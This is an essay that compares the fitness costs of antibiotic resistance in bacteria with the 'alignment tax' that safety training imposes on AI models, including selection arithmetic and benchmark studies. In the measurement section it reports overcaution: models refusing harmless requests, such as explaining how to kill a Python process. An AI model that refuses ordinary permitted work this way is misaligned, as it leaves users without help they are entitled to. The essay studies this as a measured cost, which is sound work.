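One of the new mutations shows how a single change can both restore growth and remove resistance. The protein MarR normally limits the activity of a group of genes, some of which help build pumps that expel antibiotics from the cell. In one resistant strain, a mutation in *marR* had apparently left these genes too active, which protected the bacteria from several drugs but slowed their growth. The new mutation, in the DNA that controls *marR* and its neighbours, probably made the overactive genes less active.

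The researchers put this later mutation alone into the original resistant strain. Growth increased by 4.4%, and the strain lost its resistance to multiple drugs. A fluorescent dye that had barely accumulated in the resistant cells now entered them as easily as it entered normal ones. The same mutation made sensitive bacteria grow more slowly, so it was a compensatory mutation and not a general improvement.

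In streptomycin resistance, a change in another ribosomal protein can restore the ribosome's speed without removing the protection. In the *marR* strain, however, the overactive genes caused both the protection and the loss of fitness, so the bacteria could hardly reduce one without reducing the other. An AI system that loses money by refusing to lie is in a similar position, because the refusal itself causes the loss.

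This distinction explains only some of the differences that Dunai and colleagues found between drugs. As it predicts, all five trimethoprim-resistant strains with a mutation in *folA*, the gene for the drug's target, kept their resistance. Bacteria often lost resistance to tetracycline and doxycycline. They generally kept resistance to kanamycin and tobramycin, although strains that had evolved resistance to these two drugs had especially high costs, for reasons the researchers could not explain. So a high cost alone doesn't mean that bacteria will lose a trait quickly.

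Medical records show a similar difference between drugs. After Finland restricted ciprofloxacin use, resistance to ciprofloxacin's family of drugs became less common in *E. coli* from urine samples. In Sweden, doctors cut trimethoprim use for 24 months, but the resistant samples still had their *folA* mutations and the same level of resistance. Dunai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this similarity, because patients can also carry sensitive strains. The spread of those strains could explain the Finnish result even if no resistant strain changed.

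### Why weakening is easy

Weakening can be more likely than reversion for the same reason compensation is. Only one change restores a gene's original sequence, but many can stop the gene working.

In *Plasticity in a bacterial global regulatory switch*, chloramphenicol-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* became sensitive again after fairly few transfers without the drug. Their resistance depended on the regulatory protein MexT, and insertions, deletions and other mutations had disabled it, sometimes in several different ways within one population. Some bacteria had apparently lost the whole gene. In *Resistance, heteroresistance and fitness costs drive colistin treatment failure*, sensitive descendants of a colistin-resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii* strain had outcompeted it after about 120 generations without colistin. Most of these descendants had new mutations that disabled *pmrB*, the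 gene with the original resistance mutation.

Weakening can happen even when reversion is impossible. Hernando-Amado, Laborda and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Decline of Ceftazidime Resistance in Antibiotic-Free and Sublethal Environments*, studied three strains of *P. aeruginosa* resistant to the antibiotic ceftazidime. While becoming resistant, each had lost a large piece of its chromosome, which no mutation could restore. Resistance had reduced fitness by about 20% in two strains and about 40% in the third.

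The team grew 48 populations for about 450 generations, 12 without any antibiotic and the rest with low doses of another drug, tobramycin. Resistance to ceftazidime fell in 35 of the 48, including 9 of the 12 grown without an antibiotic. The team sequenced one descendant from each population and found that none of the original mutations had reverted.

How far resistance fell depended on the starting strain: up to 128-fold in one, but at most 4-fold and 3-fold in the populations of the other two. The first strain had a mutation in *ampR*, which encodes a regulator that controls production of an enzyme that destroys ceftazidime, and its enzyme activity was up to 55 times its parent's. Five of its descendants had a second mutation in *ampR*, with four different mutations among them. These second mutations appeared to have damaged the regulator, and enzyme activity dropped sharply.

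The strain with the 40% fitness cost lost the least resistance, but all of its sequenced descendants became fitter. More generally, every descendant that kept its resistance also gained fitness. Hernando-Amado and colleagues could not firmly establish that larger gains in fitness went with larger losses of resistance. So resistance often weakens when its fitness cost falls, but the cost can also fall without any loss of resistance.

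Weakening doesn't return a strain to its original state either. The ceftazidime-resistant strains had become unusually sensitive to tobramycin because the missing piece of chromosome included genes for a pump that expels the drug. The populations that evolved without antibiotics lost much of their ceftazidime resistance but remained unusually sensitive to tobramycin.

The initial level of resistance can matter too. In *Reversion to sensitivity explains limited transmission of resistance in a hospital pathogen*, Tracy, McKaig and colleagues (2024) took daptomycin-resistant *Enterococcus faecium* from 12 hospital patients. In six, the bacteria had become resistant during treatment. The other six had resistant bacteria in their first positive blood sample, so they had probably caught a strain that was already resistant. Such a strain would have had to survive for some time without the drug.

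The researchers grew three populations from each resistant strain for 32 days without daptomycin. The share of resistant cells fell consistently in five of the six strains that had become resistant during treatment, but in only one of the six that patients had probably caught. The initial level of resistance best predicted how far it fell. In relative terms, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

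Tracy and colleagues suggest that strong but unstable resistance is lost as bacteria pass between patients, so the strains that spread tend to have a weaker, more stable form. This explanation is tentative because it is based on 12 patients. If it is right, the resistance doctors find in widespread strains is a poor guide to how strong or costly resistance was when it first evolved.

### Comparing costs at equal strength

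Biologists disagree about how often compensation weakens a trait. According to *Irreversible evolution, obstacles in fitness landscapes and persistent drug resistance* (2023), compensatory mutations usually affect how susceptible bacteria are to the drug. That is true of many of the strains above, but in the *Salmonella* experiment that Hughes and Brandis describe, almost none of the compensatory mutations noticeably changed rifampicin resistance. Knowing how the resistance works in each case is probably more useful than the general rule.

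*Epistasis-mediated compensatory evolution in a fitness landscape with adaptational tradeoffs* (Das, Mungan and Krug, 2025) models a population evolving in the presence of a stress such as an antibiotic, where every available mutation increases resistance but slows growth in the absence of the stress. The paper shows that the cost of resistance can still fall without the resistance weakening.

At first the simulated organisms quickly accumulate resistance mutations, and their stress-free growth rate falls. They then slowly recover part of the lost growth by replacing some resistance mutations with ones that reduce growth less. Das and colleagues call this exchange compensation. It is possible because the effect of each mutation depends on which others are present, so a mutation that was a net benefit early on may not be one later. In Pal and Andersson's experiment, bacteria similarly replaced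 extra copies of a resistance gene with mutations that reduced growth less.

The stress is present throughout this process, so selection maintains resistance while the cost falls. In most of the experiments above, populations evolved without this selection, so a mutation that lowered the cost by weakening resistance was as good for them as one that lowered it equally and left resistance intact.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure both growth without the drug and resistance. The model in *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs*, an earlier study of the same kind of trade-off, describes each mutation by its effects on these two traits. One standard measure of resistance is the drug concentration that halves the growth rate. The following made-up strains show why measuring growth alone isn't enough.

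| Strain | Resistance relative to a sensitive strain | Fitness cost without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Original resistant strain | 16 times | 20% |
| First descendant | 16 times | 5% |
| Second descendant | 4 times | 5% |

The cost has fallen by 15 percentage points in both descendants. In the first, compensation accounts for the entire drop. To judge the second, we would need to know what fourfold resistance cost before the strain evolved. If an earlier strain with fourfold resistance also had a cost of 5%, the entire drop comes from weaker resistance. If the earlier strain had a cost of 12%, weakening lowered the cost by 8 points and compensation lowered it by the other 7.

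Measurements with the drug present are also necessary. Schulz Zur Wiesch, Engelstädter and Bonhoeffer (2010), in *Compensation of fitness costs and reversibility of antibiotic resistance mutations*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that a compensatory mutation's benefit can differ with and without the drug. They recommend measuring the fitness of bacteria with neither mutation, only the resistance mutation, only the compensatory mutation, and both mutations, each with and without the drug. The measurements with the drug help show whether the compensatory mutation has weakened resistance.

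The same comparison applies to the alignment tax. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and scores 5 points lower on a test of general ability than an otherwise identical model without safety training. Its successor scores only 1 point lower than its own counterpart without safety training, but refuses 70 of the requests. The developer may have found a better training method or only trained the model less strictly. To find out, the developer could use the old method to produce a model that also refuses 70, and see how many points that model loses.

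## Competition with rivals that never had the trait

Most of the experiments described so far began with populations in which every cell was resistant. In a patient, some sensitive bacteria may survive the treatment, and in an AI market, some companies may never have given their models a costly value. These rivals are present from the start and can take over before the trait becomes less costly for its carriers.

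### Flasks and patients

Resistant bacteria in the laboratory almost always stay resistant after researchers remove the drug, but in patients, resistance usually declines after treatment. MacLean and Vogwill (2014) describe this discrepancy and try to explain it in *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance*.

Their clinical evidence includes volunteers who took azithromycin or clarithromycin. Resistance to this family of drugs rose quickly in their streptococci but was close to its earlier level 12 months later. In children who took amoxicillin, resistance in *Haemophilus* bacteria returned to its earlier level within 12 weeks. Resistance in the United States also rises and falls with the seasons, with a lag behind prescriptions. If most resistant bacteria had already compensated, their numbers should not depend so closely on how much of the drug people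 take.

MacLean and Vogwill also looked for studies comparing resistant and sensitive bacteria of the same species from the same setting. If compensation were widespread, the two groups should be about equally fit. In 12 of the 13 studies they found, the resistant bacteria were less fit on average. This shows that resistant strains in circulation tend to be at a disadvantage, but not how much of that disadvantage comes from resistance, because the strains can differ in other ways. The studies also measured fitness in the laboratory.

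*The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance* (Vogwill and MacLean, 2014) estimates the cost of resistance itself by combining measurements from strains that differed from their controls only in resistance. Bacteria with a chromosomal resistance mutation had an average fitness of 0.79 relative to the controls, a cost of about 20%. Bacteria that had acquired resistance on a plasmid averaged 0.91. The cost in individual studies ranged from almost nothing to more than 50%.

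Compensation does happen in patients, and the best evidence comes from tuberculosis. Even there, MacLean and Vogwill put the share of drug-resistant samples with compensatory mutations at only about 30%. In a later survey, *Limited contribution of compensatory mutations to MDR/RR-TB clustering in Hunan Province, China*, He, Tan and colleagues (2026) found probable compensatory mutations in 63 of 206 rifampicin-resistant samples (30.6%).

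He and colleagues then checked whether these strains spread more easily, by looking for groups of patients whose bacteria were genetically almost identical. About 25% of the strains with compensatory mutations belonged to such a group, compared with 36% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. No group had more than six patients, so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

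The 30% figure doesn't mean that the other 70% bear a heavy cost, because some resistance mutations leave little to compensate for.

### Why surviving sensitive bacteria matter

MacLean and Vogwill attribute the conflict mainly to the lack of competition in laboratory experiments. Researchers usually start each population from a single resistant cell, as if treatment had killed every sensitive one. In a patient, sensitive cells can survive in parts of the body that the drug reaches only at low concentrations. Some also survive high doses because they are dormant or happen to make more of the proteins that protect them.

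The survivors then compete with the resistant cells. Let R be the number of resistant cells and S the number of sensitive ones. In each generation, the ratio R/S is multiplied by w, the fitness of the resistant strain relative to the sensitive one. Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into subtraction:

ln(R/S) at time t = ln(R/S) at the start − s·t

Here s is the selection coefficient, −ln(w), and ln(R/S) is the log-odds of resistance. MacLean and Vogwill use the same model, but their printed formula has the wrong sign before the last term, so the less fit strain would take over.

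Suppose 1% of the bacteria that survive treatment are sensitive, and resistance has the average fitness cost of 20%. The log-odds of resistance start at ln(99), or about 4.6, and fall by 0.22 per generation, so the resistant share drops to half in about 21 generations. If only one survivor in a million is sensitive, the same drop takes about 62 generations. Each tenfold reduction in the sensitive share of survivors delays the drop by only about ten generations.

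Compensation is often slower than this. It took up to 60 generations in the rifampicin-resistant *Salmonella* and up to 180 in Schrag and Perrot's *E. coli*. A compensatory mutation also becomes less likely as the number of resistant cells in a patient falls.

MacLean and Vogwill think that months of antibiotics probably eliminate the sensitive strains in patients with tuberculosis or cystic fibrosis, which gives resistant bacteria time to compensate without competition. Strains that were already resistant when they infected a patient have had even longer to compensate, so *Mixed strain pathogen populations accelerate the evolution of antibiotic resistance in patients* predicts that resistance has a lower fitness cost in these strains than in ones that became resistant during treatment.

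MacLean and Vogwill's second explanation is that compensation works less well outside the laboratory. In one experiment on fusidic acid resistance in *Salmonella*, every compensatory mutation restored more fitness in laboratory medium than in mice, including those that had arisen in mice. Nobody knows how general this result is.

Their deliberately simple model keeps the fitness cost of resistance fixed and ignores how drug concentrations change during treatment. The clinical studies also rarely identify why resistance declined. Surviving sensitive bacteria could have taken over, but so could sensitive bacteria from other people or cells that had lost their resistance by mutation.

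### What happens when a country stops using a drug

Malaria provides clearer evidence that sensitive rivals can win. The malaria parasite, though not a bacterium, evolves drug resistance in a similar way. Malawi stopped using the drug chloroquine in 1993, and over the next ten years its parasites became largely sensitive again. Pennings (2026) explains in *Drug resistance reversal* that resistance had spread through Africa with a single genetic lineage, whereas the sensitive parasites that returned had the older genetic diversity. So the returning parasites were mostly descendants of parasites that had never been resistant.

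Other withdrawals have failed to reduce resistance. British doctors cut sulphonamide use by about 97% between 1991 and 1999. Over the same period, according to *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)*, sulphonamide resistance in *E. coli* from London urine samples rose from 39.2% to 45.8%.

The 85% cut in trimethoprim use in Kronoberg County, Sweden, between 2004 and 2006 also had almost no effect on how common resistance was. *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae* (Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues, 2010) compared 320 resistant *E. coli* samples from before and during the intervention. The mix of resistance genes hardly changed, which suggests that none of the common ones put the bacteria at a large disadvantage. But 78% of the samples were also resistant to ampicillin, so other antibiotics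 could have kept selecting for the same bacteria.

Laboratory tests found no cost of resistance in either the British or the Swedish case. Compensation might have removed an earlier cost before doctors cut back on the original drugs. MacLean and Vogwill call this speculative, because the resistant bacteria were often also resistant to the drugs doctors prescribed instead.

China's experience with colistin was different. Farmers had added this antibiotic to feed to make livestock grow faster, and a resistance gene called *mcr-1* had spread widely. The government banned this use in April 2017, and colistin consumption fell by 90%. According to Pennings and colleagues, resistance in *E. coli* from people, pigs and the environment then fell from 19% to 5%.

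Ogunlana, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory fine-tuning of mcr-1 increases bacterial fitness and stabilises antibiotic resistance*, asked why the decline was not faster. The share of pigs carrying *mcr-1* fell from 34% to 5.1% over about two years, or more than 1,000 bacterial generations. In the laboratory, *mcr-1* can slow growth by as much as 30%. With a fitness cost that high, a resistant share of 34% would, by the formula, fall to 5.1% in about six generations. The actual decline corresponds to a cost of about 0.2% per generation. This figure is rough because the percentages are of pigs, not bacteria, and because *mcr-1* can also spread between cells on plasmids.

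Compensation is part of the explanation. Ogunlana and colleagues tested eight versions of the gene with mutations in the DNA that controls it. Seven let the bacteria grow faster than the original did, and all eight gave at least as much resistance on a standard test. The mutations generally reduce how much of the gene's protein the cell makes. The protein protects the cell's outer membrane from colistin, but too much of it appears to damage the membrane.

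These versions were already well established by 2016, before the ban. After the ban they also declined, but more slowly than the original version. The difference was only just statistically significant. Partial compensation therefore slowed the loss of resistance without stopping it.

A related gene, *mcr-3*, also protects bacteria against colistin but has almost no fitness cost. In *Fitness costs of mobilised colistin resistance gene 3 (mcr-3)*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested samples from pigs and farm workers in eight Chinese provinces. The share with *mcr-3* rose from 0.79% in 2016 to 5.87% in 2019, during the same ban that reduced *mcr-1*. The lack of a fitness cost explains why *mcr-3* didn't decline, but something else must have caused its growth.

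Recent evidence complicates MacLean and Vogwill's account. In *Profiling the gut resistome to unlock antimicrobial resistance biology*, Chaudhry, Cazares and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which 60 healthy people took ciprofloxacin for five days. Resistance mutations spread in several species of gut bacteria, lasted for more than ten weeks and had no detectable fitness cost. Yet when 16 European countries reduced their use of drugs in ciprofloxacin's family, resistance in *E. coli* fell in 15 of them. Pennings calls the two findings an apparent contradiction.

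A very small cost could explain both. If gut bacteria divide about twice a day, a cost of 0.2% per generation would lower the resistant share from 99% to 98.7% in ten weeks and to 50% in about three years. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Pennings deliberately collected successful reversals, and she warns that researchers may never publish some of the failures, so her examples can't show how often withdrawing a drug works. They do show that resistance can disappear from a whole country, and the comparison of *mcr-1* with *mcr-3* suggests that the fitness cost of resistance matters a great deal.

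### When the cost keeps falling

The hypothetical figures below illustrate the arithmetic of extending MacLean and Vogwill's model to a cost that falls. They apply to any costly trait, so "carriers" can mean resistant bacteria or AI systems with a costly value, and a round is one generation of either. The cost is always relative to the current rivals.

Suppose 99% of the population carries the trait and s starts at 0.2, which corresponds to a fitness of about 0.82. If s never changes, carriers fall to half the population in about 23 rounds and to 1% in about 46.

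Now let the cost fall smoothly, halving every k rounds. The log-odds still drop in every round, but by less and less. Adding up all the drops, however long the competition lasts, gives a finite total:

total loss of log-odds = s₀k / ln 2

where s₀ is the starting cost. For s₀ = 0.2 and k = 10, the total is about 2.9. The log-odds start at 4.6, so they level off at about 1.7, and carriers keep about 85% of the population for good.

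| Time for the cost to halve | Total loss of log-odds | Final share of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.9 | 85% |
| 16 rounds | 4.6 | 50% |
| 20 rounds | 5.8 | 24% |
| Never | No limit | 0% |

In this example, carriers remain the majority if the trait's cost halves in less than about 16 rounds, and otherwise become a minority. The trait survives either way, even though its cost never quite reaches zero and rivals therefore always have some advantage.

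Half of the total loss happens in the first k rounds, when the cost is highest, so early delays in reducing the cost lower the carriers' final share the most. If the cost stayed at 0.2 for ten rounds before it began to halve every ten, the final share of carriers would be 43% instead of 85%. Carriers avoid these early losses if they reduce the cost while the antibiotic, or its equivalent in AI, still protects them.

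The outcome also depends on the carriers' starting share. Halving the cost every ten rounds reduces the ratio of carriers to rivals about 18-fold in total, whatever the starting ratio. Carriers that start at 99% of the population end at 85%, but those that start at 50% end at only about 5%. If half of all AI systems have a value, its cost would therefore have to fall much faster for the value to remain common.

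A cost that falls towards zero can still eliminate the trait if it falls too slowly. Suppose the first halving takes ten rounds and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before. The cost after t rounds is then 0.2/(1 + t/10), and the total loss of log-odds is 2 ln(1 + t/10), which grows without limit. Carriers fall to half of the population after about 90 rounds and to 1% after about 980.

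This slower pattern may be more realistic. It fits Qi and colleagues' finding that compensation was concentrated where resistance had reduced fitness the most. Developers may also fix the largest sources of the alignment tax first and then find each further reduction harder.

### When the cost stops falling

Some costs may never fall below a certain level. For example, an AI system with a value that rules out a profitable act may still forgo that profit, however efficiently it applies the value.

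If the cost again starts at 0.2 but can't fall below 0.01, the part above this floor starts at 0.19 and halves every ten rounds. In total, this part lowers the carriers' log-odds by about 2.7 from the initial 4.6, which by itself would leave them with about 86% of the population. But the floor lowers the log-odds by another 0.01 every round, so carriers fall to half the population after about 185 rounds and to 1% after about 645.

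Lowering the floor delays this but doesn't prevent it. With a floor of 0.001, carriers fall to half after about 1,700 rounds. If a round lasts as long as one of Lo and Zhao's AI generations, which is three months to a year, 185 rounds would take roughly 46 to 185 years, and 1,700 rounds would take at least four centuries. A small floor might therefore make little practical difference for a long time, unless AI systems begin to compete over much shorter cycles.

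Carriers can survive permanently against rivals that never had the trait if its cost falls towards zero fast enough, even when the rivals always keep a slight advantage. If the cost has a minimum above zero, carriers eventually disappear unless something else favours them, such as an antibiotic or customers who insist on the value.

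## What the alignment tax consists of and how it is measured

The calculations above treat the cost of a trait as a single number, s. Microbiologists can measure it in a competition experiment, but AI researchers have no equivalent. They measure several costs in different units, and none directly shows how fast an aligned system would lose ground to a rival.

### The components

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike sorts the costs into lost performance, development effort and time. Researchers usually express lost performance in percentage points on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly before safety training and 55% afterwards, it has lost 5 points.

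Refusing harmless requests also makes a model less useful, but most benchmarks don't measure this because their questions don't look dangerous. An overcautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. Researchers can measure this problem as the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested Google's open model Gemma-3 on the hardest of its harmless requests in English. The model refused 22% of them, while a version without safety alignment refused none.

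Extra training takes computing power. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measure this in petaflop/s-days in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3, the model they started from, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The two further stages they list took 4.9 and 60, which together add about 1.8%. This figure leaves out experimental runs and the pay of about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers.

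Some safety measures use extra computing power for every answer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got language models to act as a polite and helpful assistant by putting 4,600 words of example conversations before each request. The model has to process those words every time unless the developer finds a way around it. Developers can express this extra computation as a percentage of the computing power per answer, or as seconds of waiting.

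The last component is delay, measured in days or weeks. A model that is otherwise ready on 1 March but passes its safety tests on 22 March is delayed by three weeks. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* treats delay separately because a method can do well on cost and performance and still be ready too late. It classes training advanced AI systems to have human values as such a method, since this is probably harder to get right than other approaches.

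### The usual formula

Most papers measure only the first component. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

Δ = score before safety training − score after safety training

where both scores come from the same general tests. A positive Δ is a loss. Its size depends on which tests the researchers choose and which model they count as "before". It also depends on how safe the model becomes, which the formula doesn't include at all.

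Even a carefully measured Δ describes one training run, not the effect of the value in general. Sun and colleagues think that safety training partly overwrites what the model had learned, but they add that poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and training settings can also lower the score. Two developers could therefore give their models the same value and see different drops in score, just as two mutations at the same position in a ribosomal protein can both give resistance but differ in how much they reduce fitness.

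### The first measurements

Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On two tests of Python programming, the example conversations lowered the smaller models' scores but noticeably raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conversations lowered scores slightly, by a similar amount at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected the scores far more than the conversations did.

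Example conversations are a mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more. InstructGPT's training was stronger. Even after OpenAI had recovered most of the lost performance, the model scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. Yet contractors who compared the two models' answers to customers' prompts preferred InstructGPT's about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples to help it follow instructions.

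The reading tests measured a skill that few customers wanted. Only 2.6% of the prompts were questions about a supplied text, like those in SQuAD and DROP, while 46% were requests to write something new. The contractors were not customers, and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on the judgments of people like them. But contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

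### Reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the tax on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gave one such model, s1.1-32B, extra training on 1,000 safety examples. The examples came from either DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed train of thought and a refusal, or SafeChain, which contains longer reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and science, and counted how many of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

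| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |

By the usual formula, the tax is 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. But the SafeChain model still gave harmful answers to about 31% of the harmful questions, so the two figures correspond to different levels of safety. A fair comparison needs a DirectRefusal model that also gives about 31% harmful answers, just as bacteria that have lost part of their resistance need to be compared with equally resistant bacteria.

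The choice of comparison model matters just as much. The SafeChain model scores 7.1 points below the reasoning model it came from, but 15.5 points above the version that had no reasoning training. For questions about competition, the right comparison is with the model a rival would sell, which here is probably the reasoning model without safety training.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models, using only the science test. With SafeChain, one model lost 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Some of the differences in the main experiment are small in absolute terms. For example, s1.1-32B scored 10 points lower with SafeChain on one mathematics test, but that test has only 30 questions, so the model got three more wrong.

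### The cost in different languages

In an August 2026 study, Yoon and colleagues had an AI judge compare answers directly. They paired each of four open models with a version that had no safety alignment, and gave both versions harmless requests that look dangerous, 300 in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai). The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and decided which was more helpful. Native speakers of three of the languages checked a sample. When both the speakers and the judge chose a winner, they agreed 88–93% of the time.

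The study's measure of cost is how often the version without safety alignment won. At 50%, neither version is more helpful overall.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax is consistently higher for people who use other languages than for English speakers. Their figures support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama-3.3 shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the opposite. They suggest that Qwen3's safety training hardly takes effect outside English. However, on a separate set of dangerous prompts, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 3–10% of the time in the other languages and 7% in English, so it seems to have been about as safe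 in those languages as in English.

Where there was a gap, its size depended on the kind of request. On ordinary requests that don't look dangerous, it shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. A developer who tested only ordinary requests, or only English, would have missed most of the gap. Refusals accounted for much of it on the hardest requests. On the easier ones, both versions usually answered, and the judge's preference depended mainly on how much useful information the answers contained.

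Most of the costs in the table are below 50%, which means the judge usually found the safety-aligned version more helpful. In English, the safety-aligned Gemma-3 won 82.5% of the time despite its refusals. Safety alignment may not explain all of this difference, because the versions without it also scored slightly lower on tests unrelated to safety.

### From test scores to lost customers

None of these figures is a selection coefficient (s). In a market, s depends on how many customers or developers switch to a rival because of the tax, which benchmarks don't measure.

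The same benchmark loss can occur with very different values of s. Suppose an aligned model scores 5 points lower than its rival, and each has 500,000 customers. If a net 5,000 customers switch to the rival in one round, the totals become 495,000 and 505,000, and s is ln(505/495), or about 0.02. If no customer notices the 5 points, s is zero. If half of the aligned model's customers switch, s is about 1.1.

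s can also change while the tax stays the same. Customers who care most about the missing 5 points will leave first, and those who remain may care more about convenience or the value itself. A forecast based on the first round would then overestimate later losses.

If one large developer drops an alignment technique because of its tax, millions of users may lose the value at once, even if none of them would have chosen to switch models.

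No one seems to have published a measurement of how many customers leave a model because of an alignment tax. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* suggests that AI services will struggle to keep customers when something cheaper and better is always about to appear. If so, even a small tax could lead many customers to switch, but this argument rests on incentives rather than a count of customers who switched.

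### When everyone's costs fall

The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five AI benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarises work by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Estimates vary with the test and the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

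At these prices, a safety check that adds 5% to the cost of each answer would have cost 1.5 cents per question at first and 0.002 cents later. The absolute cost has almost vanished, but a rival without the check would have benefited from the same fall in prices and would still be about 5% cheaper. Similarly, mutations that helped resistant and sensitive bacteria alike left the resistant bacteria at the same relative disadvantage.

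The absolute cost can still matter, because it affects whether customers bother to switch. Someone who asks 100 questions a month would save $1.50 by avoiding the check at the earlier price, but only a fifth of a cent at the later one. But a company that spends its savings from the lower price on more questions has the same bill as before, so it can still save about 5% by switching.

The computing power used for safety work, relative to the rest of the system, changes only if the two grow or shrink at different rates. If a developer used ten times as much computing power as GPT-3 for the original training and kept InstructGPT's later stages at the same size, their share would fall from 1.8% to 0.18%. The share can also rise. If an answer takes 100 units of computing power and its safety check takes 5, the check adds 5%. If the answer later takes only 10 units and the check still takes 5,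 the check adds 50%.

A delay puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when the whole industry is improving quickly. When the cost of achieving a given score falls 13-fold a year, it falls by about 19% a month. A developer that always adopts improvements a month late would therefore pay about 24% more than its rivals for the same performance. A few weeks of safety testing could matter more to such a developer than a 5% overhead on each answer.

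### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue that the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment makes a system more capable. Their main example is training on human feedback, which turned language models that often ignored instructions into useful assistants. Contractors who rated the models' outputs preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. If a safety technique improved performance that much, developers would have to adopt it to stay competitive, even if they didn't care about safety.

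The dispute over whether the alignment tax can be negative is partly about definitions. In the usual formula, the tax (Δ) is negative when the score rises after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which deals with safety training for reasoning models, counts a tax only when the score falls, so the tax can't be less than zero. The scale on LessWrong also starts at no tax.

Critics also object to the comparison behind the claim. Training on human feedback can teach a model both to follow instructions, which every developer wants, and to refuse dangerous ones. The critics would compare the aligned model with one trained the same way to be helpful but not trained to refuse, and they expect the second model to be slightly more useful to its customers. Similarly, an AI system may perform better if it thinks through the consequences of a plan before acting, but it takes a little longer to check whether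 the plan is ethical as well as whether it will work.

Another objection is that even alignment work that improves performance puts a developer behind if spending the same money on something else would have improved performance more.

The selection argument should use the critics' comparison, because a rival without the trait can copy any technique that helps. For example, it can train its model to follow instructions without training it to refuse. The value has a negative tax only if the rival can't get the benefit without the value. In that case s is also negative, and the value spreads even if its cost doesn't fall. A developer could test this by training two models on the same helpfulness data, adding the value to only one, and seeing which keeps more of its customers.

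## How developers lower the alignment tax

Developers can lower the alignment tax by changing a model's training data, how each training step alters the model, or what checks its answers afterwards. Any of these can raise an aligned model's test scores. But as with bacteria, the improvement can also come from weakening the trait, or from a change that would have helped any model, aligned or not.

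### A test with four models

To test whether an engineering change counts as compensation, a developer can train four models: one with safety training, one with the change, one with both, and one with neither. Schulz Zur Wiesch and colleagues recommend the same four combinations for bacteria. Here is a made-up result on a test of general ability.

| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
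| Model without safety training | 60 | 61 |
| Model with safety training | 55 | 59 |

The safety-trained model gains 4 points and the model without safety training gains 1, so the tax falls from 5 points to 2. That means 3 of the 4 points count as compensation. If both models had gained 4, the tax would still be 5 and the change would be a general improvement. This comparison assumes that the safety-trained model is as safe as before.

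Three models are often enough, because many of the methods below change only the safety training and so have no effect on a model without it.

### Mixing ordinary data back in

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages. GPT-3 first learned to imitate answers that contractors had written. A separate model then learned to predict which answers people prefer, and finally OpenAI adjusted the language model to score well with this predictor. During the last stage, the language model also kept practising on its original kind of training text. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the method, which amounts to maximising

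predicted human preference + γ × fit to the original text

A larger γ puts more weight on the old skills, and γ = 0 turns the mixing off. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the models to GPT-3 both with and without mixing, so mixing in the old text did not undo the new training.

GPT-3 had not lost any skills, so further training on its original data would probably have helped it little. Mixing that data into InstructGPT's training therefore looks like compensation when InstructGPT is compared with GPT-3. But a rival model trained to follow instructions and never refuse would probably lose the same skills, and its developer could restore them in the same way. The mixing may not have reduced InstructGPT's disadvantage against that rival at all.

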